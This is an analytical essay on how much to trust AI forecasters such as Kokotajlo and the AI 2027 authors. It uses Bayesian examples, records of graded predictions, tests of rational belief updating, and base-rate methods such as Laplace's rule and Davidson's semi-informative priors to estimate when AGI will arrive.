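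In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* seemed implausible to her but that his record made her nervous. She asked how much that record should raise her confidence that he was generally right. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. How much it should depends on how easily a person without unusual skill could have built up the same record.

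### How many lucky forecasters to expect

Suppose 1,000 people make bold predictions about technology and only ten of them are skilled. A skilled forecaster gets each call right with a probability of 0.7, and everyone else with a probability of 0.3. After five independent calls each, the expected numbers of people with a perfect record are:

skilled: 10 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.7

unskilled: 990 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 2.4

About four people get all five predictions right, and the chance that each is skilled is 1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 2.4), or about 0.41. That is up from 0.01, but luck is still the more likely explanation. Each has about a 0.46 chance of getting a sixth prediction right, compared with 0.30 for someone picked at random.

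If all five calls depended on one assumption, such as that larger language models would keep getting better, they would succeed or fail together, and five correct calls would count as only one. About 7 skilled and 297 unskilled people would then have a perfect record, and the chance that someone with that record was skilled would be only 0.02.

Forgotten misses similarly weaken the evidence of skill. If each person made ten predictions and the public remembers only that five came true, the chance of skill is about 0.06, because an unskilled forecaster gets at least five out of ten right 15% of the time. Vague wording also helps unskilled forecasters, because it lets a lenient judge count wrong predictions as correct. If the judge does this for half of them, the two success rates rise to 0.85 and 0.65, and the chance of skill after five independent hits is about 0.04.

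These figures depend on how surprising each hit was and on how rare skill is, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 1,000 forecasters were skilled, one with five independent hits would have a 0.88 chance of being skilled. Under the original assumption about rarity, if skilled forecasters had an even chance of making some call correctly and others only a 5% chance, that one success would imply a 0.09 chance of skill, which is higher than the chance after two ordinary hits.

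### The predictions of 2021

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. He admitted to making up many details and fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He challenged anyone who held this against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that he was lucky, because few people seem to have published anything comparable that year. But if others did and were wrong, hardly anyone would remember them.

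The fullest independent check is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the story's first three years.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo correctly predicted the order in which AI developed, from programs that predict text to chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" as they work, then teams of AI agents. He expected AI companies' revenue in 2023 to cover the cost of training their models, and he called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

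He wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological territories. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead.

The evaluator spent roughly an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and counted even "the hype is building" as a prediction. One item shows how much the grades depend on the judge. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, which the evaluator listed among his most impressive predictions and Collier listed among the things that didn't happen. The evaluator also gave Kokotajlo a much higher average score than Arb Research gave Isaac Asimov, but concedes that the comparison is unfair because Asimov was predicting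 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's graded predictions were for less than four years ahead, and the share that were plainly wrong rose from one in nine for 2022 to five in 16 for 2024.

The 19 successes are also far from independent. Kokotajlo says he started from existing technology, kept asking what the obvious next step was, and extended trends in model size from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Most of his technical successes therefore follow from one belief, that language models would keep improving and companies would turn them into agents. That belief was unusual in 2021, so it deserves more credit than one ordinary success, but less than 19 independent ones.

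Kokotajlo now thinks he was wrong about propaganda, censorship and the divided internet partly because he assumed that technology companies would keep using moderation to influence political debate. These three mistakes may therefore also count as one. The story is good evidence that he understood language models unusually early, but it is much weaker evidence that he has a general talent for prediction.

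### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* describes AI improving steadily through 2025 and 2026, fully automating coding early in 2027, and reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast various quantities had changed with the scenario's predictions and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%.

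Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that no AI system beat the score predicted for August 2025 on a test of computer use until 3 October.

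The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. The AI Futures Project explains that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they would have dominated that average. Averaging by category is sensible and made the forecasts look worse, but it affected the result as much as the later revision did. The August figure of 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came after the authors had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 tests such as SWE-bench Verified.

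Grading a scenario on pace is generous, because it assumes that events are following the scenario's path and measures only how quickly. At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. This adjustment helps date the transition only if the later chapters are roughly right, and the predictions graded so far come from the early ones. Someone who thinks that AI will never take over its own development could have expected much the same progress in 2025, so the accuracy of the early chapters provides little evidence about whether it will (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

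Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research bears on it more directly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of schedule.

The scenario's many details should not count heavily for or against its authors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. They thought the chance of an AI developing the particular goals their fictional AI does was perhaps 10% or 20%. Even ten independent details with an 80% chance each would all come true only about 11% of the time.

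### The most likely year and the median

The title of *AI 2027* has caused a misunderstanding about what its authors predicted. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

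In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland reports that when AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers, including The Guardian, later compared the old forecast's most likely year (its mode) with new figures that were not modes, which exaggerated how far the forecast had shifted later. Lifland accepts part of the blame, because the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

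The distinction matters for grading because the forecaster in the example gives even the most likely year only a 20% chance. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be only weak evidence against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes a similar calculation about warnings. Suppose a person gives even odds to two theories. In the first, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and in the second, it has no chance. After three new weapons and no strike, the person should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability.

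### Technology and politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that a record like Kokotajlo's is becoming less relevant. "Alpha" is an investors' term for an advantage over the market. Nardo thinks the best AI forecasters gained their advantage by taking steady technical trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. But the course of AI will depend more and more on politics, the economy and culture, which these forecasters have predicted less well. Trend lines don't show how the public will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

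Kokotajlo's failed predictions about propaganda and the divided internet fit this argument, and so do the errors in *AI 2027*. The scenario had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this miss and lists public attention to AI as the authors' biggest error. The evaluator of the 2021 story also had the impression, from skimming the list rather than counting, that its technical claims were more accurate than its social ones.

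Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts show a similar pattern. His long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between America and China. *How did Leo do* (2026) checks the essay's claims. In the discussion of that paper, one participant judged the predictions good overall, except perhaps for the race with China, which was central to the essay.

The pattern is less clear than it appears from Nardo's lists. Nardo counts AI companies' revenue among the mostly technical successes, but revenue depends on customers as well as engineering. Kokotajlo also foresaw a conflict between America and China over chips, though he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He predicted, too, that AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026. Some of his misses, such as the role of the game Diplomacy, were technical. The errors about China in *AI 2027*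 and Aschenbrenner's essay may also come from one shared assumption, so the comparison rests on only a few independent cases.

Nardo's conclusion is still plausible because it agrees with Tetlock's 25-year study, in which experts did much better on nuclear weapons than on borders. Nardo's further claim, that vaguer forecasts are a sign of the same problem, is weaker. The 2021 story gave a single path, while *AI 2027* came with probabilities and two endings, but forecasters may become less definite because they are more careful about uncertainty.

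The AI Futures Project has in effect limited what it forecasts. Since August 2026, its dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Before that, the authors had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for one. Suppose the project gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on this assumption, and a reader sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. The reader should put the overall chance of a 2027 arrival at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Kokotajlo's technical record is a reason to trust the 60%, but it gives the reader very little help in estimating the chance of a slowdown.

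### How far a rational forecaster's mind should change

Critics often complain that forecasters like these keep changing the date. To judge that complaint, we need to know how much the date should change when a forecaster responds correctly to evidence.

A rational forecaster's expected future credence equals her present one. If she thinks next month's evidence will on average leave her at 60%, she has reason to be at 60% today. She can still sometimes predict the direction of a change, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence will rise. The rise would be small, and the 1% chance of a fall to zero balances it exactly.

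Carlsmith adapts another example from Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign a mile downstream saying the river is safe. If she sees no sign, her risk rises to 10%, so she should be 80% confident that she will become more worried. But a rational person never gives more than a 1/x chance to her credence becoming x times as large. For example, she can't think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double.

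In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He soon more than doubled that estimate, although much of what alarmed him was progress he had already expected. He concluded that the first estimate had been too low. He advises admitting the mistake in such cases, since keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency prolongs the error.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that requires no knowledge of the subject. They define two quantities for a forecaster whose credence in some event is p:

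uncertainty = p(1 − p)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

If she revises her probability from p to q, her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). She expects q to equal p on average, so she expects this difference to average zero. Over many forecasts, total movement should therefore equal the total fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. If she becomes certain with hardly any movement, she is probably giving too little weight to new evidence.

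Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the balance. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

Suppose a forecaster says 50%, 20%, 50% and then 80%. Each step is 0.3, so her movement, the sum of the squared steps, is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p) for a forecast p, falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09. For a rational forecaster the two quantities are equal on average, and her movement is three times the drop. But this one path is only weak evidence that she is irrational, because a perfectly rational person could follow it up to 16% of the time.

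Even the final outcome wouldn't show that she revised her forecasts too much. Her total movement will be 0.31 if the event happens and 0.91 if it doesn't. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% would exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cut-off is about 1.31.

The test works much better on large samples. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler add in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people tend to react too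 much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so the same forecaster could make both mistakes.

### The changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries used other definitions.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
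|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The project moved its dates slightly earlier in August 2026 and much earlier in November. Kokotajlo, who had expected progress sooner than his colleagues, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought 2027 likely, and some again had a median in 2027 for the arrival of AI that beats top experts.

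These revisions look large, but Augenblick and Rabin's test can't measure them because it requires probabilities for one fixed event. They prove that a sequence of expected values, however much it varies, can't show irrationality unless we know how wide a range the forecaster thought possible. Median dates pose the same problem, because a move from 2027 to 2030 could reflect either a large or a small change in the probability of AGI by 2028.

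Median dates can also drift predictably for good reasons. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does will always have a median about six and a half years away. She can be 90% confident that, a year from now, AGI won't have arrived and her median date will be a year later. So a date that keeps receding doesn't necessarily show bad faith. But the passage of time alone can't explain why Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025.

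The explanation for Lifland's revisions has to come from his and his colleagues' reasons, which the history partly records. He moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after underestimating AI's progress on two tests, and from 2035 to 2032 partly because scores on a test of AI research were higher than he expected. In July 2025 he moved it two years later, in part after correcting the group's model. These are good reasons, although the correction concerned his own mistake more than new information about the world. A less reassuring reason is that he attributes a three-year move in 2024 at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

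Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A run in one direction can happen even when each revision is reasonable, but a long one suggests that he was adjusting too slowly. That would be the opposite of the complaint that the authors change their minds too often, at least for those years.

The revision of November 2026 has a clearer justification, because forecasters should name the relevant evidence in advance and revise their forecasts when it arrives. In February, the AI Futures Project had listed the measures it would watch during the year, and the first was how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's report then provided an estimate of this. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

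The size of the revision is also compatible with rational forecasting. Suppose one of the authors had raised their probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving by the end of 2027 from 25% to 60%. Under Carlsmith's limit, a rational forecaster who starts at 25% could expect to rise to 60% up to 42% of the time.

It is harder to say whether the evidence was strong enough. METR estimated the total acceleration at about 2x, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and only guessed how much of it was due to AI. A figure at the low end of that range would probably be much less surprising. The authors published quickly because of the urgency, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

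The surprise is a better reason for criticism than the new date. In August the authors had said that they felt somewhat more confident, partly, Kokotajlo explained, because three methods of predicting the automation of coding had "independently" produced nearly the same answer. But the same people had chosen the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, they saw a result to which their model had given a very low probability. One surprise at the 4% level could be bad luck, but it suggests that their range of possibilities had been too narrow.

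Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later, and have usually said why, so they aren't simply postponing AGI whenever it doesn't arrive. But the changes are a good reason not to rely on any one of their dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in less than two years, so some of those moves must have taken him further from the right answer, whatever it is.

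Frequent revision also gives admirers more predictions to choose from. They can quote what Kokotajlo said in 2023 and in November 2026 if AGI arrives in 2027, or what he said in November 2025 if it arrives in 2030. A fair score would include every forecast, weighted by how long he held it.

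## Base rates for an event that has never happened

A forecaster needs a starting number to revise, and superforecasters usually take theirs from a base rate. The most obvious base rate for AGI is zero, because AGI arrived in none of the 70 years from 1957 to 2026. That is little help, since few people would conclude from it that AGI will never arrive. A forecaster can instead count how often similar events have happened, but then has to decide which events are similar.

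### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn, who described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. In his example, John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. He has a 90% chance of being harmed based on the figure for English people, but a 90% chance of being helped based on the figure for people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct. Every person and every event belongs to countless classes, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use.

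The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By this rule, Smith should look for figures on English people with tuberculosis. This is good advice when such figures exist, but somebody has to judge when a class is too small to be reliable, and two narrow classes may overlap without either containing the other.

Roth and Tolbert discuss a standard example in which a thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of those present are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a former scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which of the last two figures to use, because Alfred is the only person in the narrower class of Canadian former scouts.

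The totals in this example happen to show that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. None of the three frequencies showed this. It follows from a fact about how the classes overlap, and for a new kind of event there may be no such fact to find.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the reference class problem affect other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability as frequency in a class. If probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, it depends on how one divides up the cases. If it is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, it depends on which evidence one includes. If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, it depends on how one describes the set-up. People who treat probabilities as credences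 can avoid the problem by accepting any coherent set of credences, but Hájek objects that this leaves it unclear why such numbers should guide anyone's decisions. If they require credences to reflect known frequencies, they face the problem again because they have to specify which frequencies.

The main reply is that all probabilities are conditional. Smith has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and it is a mistake to ask for an unconditional one. Hájek takes this view and thinks it removes the puzzle about which class is the true one. But he concedes that a practical problem remains, since Smith still has to decide whether to go to Madeira.

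Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had suggested that doctors could avoid the reference class problem by treating probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that this misses the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations to rely on. Likewise, a forecaster who calls a 60% probability of AGI "just my credence" still has to give other people a reason to share it.

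A hospital that predicts readmissions for thousands of patients can learn from the results which reference classes give accurate predictions. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to justify their choice of reference class in some other way.

### The classes that people have proposed

| Class | What AGI would share with its members | What the class implies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Uses throughout the economy | Effects that spread over decades |
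| Jumps in the world's growth rate | A large and lasting acceleration | A new jump within about a century |
| Predictions of a new world, good or evil | The hopes and fears of the people who predict it | A chance close to zero |
| New sources of design, such as life and human intelligence | A new process that creates complex things | Change far beyond what past trends suggest |
| Ambitious research goals | Scientists who are deliberately pursuing it | A fair chance of success, often after many decades |

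Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies can transform society, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They offer "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

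This class can suggest how long a technology takes to spread once it exists, but it can't give the odds that someone will invent one, because it includes only technologies that arrived, such as electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. That objection seems right, because farming also spread slowly and is a leading member of the next class.

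In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided two million years of world production into three periods of roughly steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In a later version of the paper, he wrote that each period multiplied production by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Multiplying production by a few hundred takes about eight doublings, or roughly 120 years at the present pace of one doubling every 15 years. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the current period had already lasted about a century. This fits his suggestion that a new, much faster period might begin within the next hundred years.

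The growth rate of that new period is much harder to pin down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, quotes a longer series of Hanson's in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles every 15 years. The speed-ups are about 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold. If the next speed-up matched one of these, the economy would double every 37, 20 or 96 days. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's extrapolation as one to two weeks, while *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a range from one month to four years. Three speed-ups are too few to narrow this down, and the series switches from brain size to population to economic output. The series is also not specific to AI. Something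 else could start a new period of growth, and AGI could conceivably arrive without starting one.

Yudkowsky's essay also describes an argument by a blogger called taw, who put belief in an AI "Singularity" in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and gave that class a success rate of zero. The class groups predictions by a feature of the believers, which is relevant if wishful or fearful thinking produces most such beliefs but has no bearing on whether a particular machine will work. The zero also depends on what counts as a new world, since anyone who predicted in 1780 that machines would bring one was right. Predictions of human extinction could never add a success to the record, because nobody would be left to record it.

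Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design if he had to choose a reference class. Both events began a new way of producing complex things, and anyone who had extrapolated from the preceding era would have been badly wrong. But this class has only two members, and he offers it mainly to show how easy it is to find a class that favours one's own side.

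The last class in the table comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson lists 11 major achievements that scientific fields had worked towards, with a median completion time of 75 years. A project that began in 1956 and took 75 years would finish in 2031. But the list contains only successes, and a field that gave up is much less likely to be remembered. Davidson tries to correct for this and still considers the class the most informative one he uses, because AI researchers are explicitly trying to build AGI.

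Kahneman advises using several reference classes in such cases. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he says that if their statistics agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". The statistics for the AGI classes disagree about as much as they could. The classes also concern different things: two cover the effects of a technology or the speed of growth, and only the class of research goals bears directly on whether and when someone will achieve AGI.

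### What "outside view" has come to mean

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in 2005, starting from Kahneman and Lovallo's work. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, denied that there is any outside view of when AI will arrive. He said that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from a single source, and that analogies don't qualify because people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer should be.

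Hanson pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such condition. He proposed using the class of predictions about events that the predictor called unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". Unlike Kahneman's curriculum team, which had an obvious class and an expert in the room who knew the figures, Hanson picked a class whose results he could already guess.

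Hanson (2005), in a reply under the same title, granted that dropping cases because of their effect on the result produces bias. But he thought inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, just as simple linear formulas often beat the intuitions of professionals. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning against treating problems as unique. Yudkowsky's strict standard makes that mistake easier, because any forecaster can find some way in which the present case is new.

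The experiments Yudkowsky reviewed in his later essay tested predictions about routine tasks. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, and those who didn't expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they said they usually did. A new essay or round of Christmas shopping is as similar to past ones as those are to each other. Farming, industry and AGI are not similar in this way, so the experiments give no reason to trust a forecast of AGI based on the other two. Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival analogies "reference class tennis", and complained that people say "Outside view!" to end arguments that should continue.

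Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument. He thought inside and outside views lie on a continuum, from using surface features of known value to using longer chains of inference about hidden workings. In either case, he judged a concept by how well it had served the people who used it before, and he invited Yudkowsky to show such a record for "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair demand, but Hanson's growth periods don't have a record of successful predictions either.

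By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard called an outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One forecasting model was on both this list and his list of things called an "inside view". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he worried that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the actual method.

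One reviewer of the post thought that misuse was a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that people should ask each other what they mean. Another kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth periods an outside view makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

The dispute is partly about terminology, but Kahneman and Lovallo's evidence covers classes with many similar members, and no reference class for AGI has many similar members. A forecaster may still use these classes. But the evidence that outside views beat inside views came from homework and business projects, and it doesn't transfer to a class of three or four dissimilar events merely because both approaches are called "outside views".

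### Laplace's rule

One method uses as its data the fact that AGI has not yet been developed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, *p*, and assumed that, before any observations, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This assumption applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them.

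For AGI, each year is a trial and every trial has failed. If the chance of success is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Small values of *p* make such a run more likely, so they gain weight. The expected value of *p* after *n* failures is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 70 failures the chance for next year is 1/72. The rule works as if two extra trials had taken place before the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. This is also why a record of no successes doesn't justify a forecast of zero, whether the record concerns AGI or predictions of a new world.

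Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied before any research has taken place. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year. Nobody familiar with research would have accepted these numbers in 1956, and a forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 70 years without AGI.

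Davidson's solution is to choose the starting chance separately. In the simplest version of his formula, the chance of success next year after *n* failures is

1/(*n* + *m*)

where 1/*m* is the chance for the very first year. Laplace's rule is the case where *m* = 2. If *m* = 100, AGI had a 1% chance in the first year and an even chance within the first 99 years.

The chance of ten more failures is the product of ten fractions:

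(*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + *m*) × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) × … × (*n* + *m* + 8)/(*n* + *m* + 9)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/(*n* + *m* + 9). After 70 failed years (*n* = 70), the chance for 2027 to 2036 is about 12% (10/81) if *m* = 2, about 6% (10/179) if *m* = 100, and about 3% (10/379) if *m* = 300.

For someone who starts with *m* = 300, the 70 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, because a project that was likely to take centuries would probably have failed for 70 years anyway. A very low forecast therefore has to come mainly from a belief about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. A 0.1% chance over the next ten years requires an *m* of about 9,900, which means believing in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within that many years.

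Davidson chooses *m* by consulting reference classes. The last column below puts his figures into the formula with 70 failed years.

| Class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 8% |
| Ambitious research goals, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 3% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% |
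| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 6% |

The figure for conjectures comes from data on how long mathematicians took to settle them, and is the best measured of the four classes. Davidson considers it the least informative, though, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. For transformed societies, he assumes only two examples in history. The limit in the last row is a check on the method. If ten fields are each pursuing a transformative technology and all of them are given high odds, the method will predict a series of revolutions that nobody expects.

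Davidson settles on a first-year chance of about 1/300, with 1/1,000 to 1/100 as a reasonable range. But he calls all his arguments fairly weak, and says he chose these reference classes because he could get a number out of them, not because they were the most relevant. Choosing *m* therefore raises the reference class problem again, though his formula makes it much easier to see how much depends on that choice.

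A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, calls the method useless because there was no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson replies to this type of objection that the trials are only a device and that the formula expresses a probability distribution over the total time the project will take. Anyone who expects even odds of success within 299 years has in effect chosen *m* = 300. This answers the objection about trials, but the forecaster still has to justify the 299 years.

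### Counting effort instead of years

The calculation so far counts a year in which a handful of people worked on AI the same as a year in which companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. It seems more sensible to count trials by effort. Davidson does this in two ways, defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase either in the total years of work researchers have put into AI or in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems.

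For *k* future trials after *n* failures, the chance of success is *k*/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1). The result depends on how large the next ten years are compared with everything before them. Measured by the calendar, they are one-seventh of the past. If a trial is instead one doubling of computation, with 60 doublings so far and 20 more in the next ten years (illustrative figures), they are a third of the past. For a fair comparison, we can choose *m* so that the chance of having succeeded by now is 19%, as it is in the calendar version with *m* = 300. That requires *m* to be about 257, and the chance for the next ten years becomes 20 ÷ (60 + 257 + 19), or about 6%, compared with 3% when we count years.

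In 2021, Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The last column assumes that serious work began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
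| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Within reason, the starting date matters less than the choice of trial. Davidson gets a 4.2% chance by 2036 if he starts in 1956, and 2.7% if he includes earlier years but weights each year by economic growth (both with *m* = 300). Because little technological progress happened in most of those earlier years, the weighting reduces the whole period before 1956 to 220 modern years. Counting every year equally since 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would add thousands of failures and lower the chance to about 0.2%.

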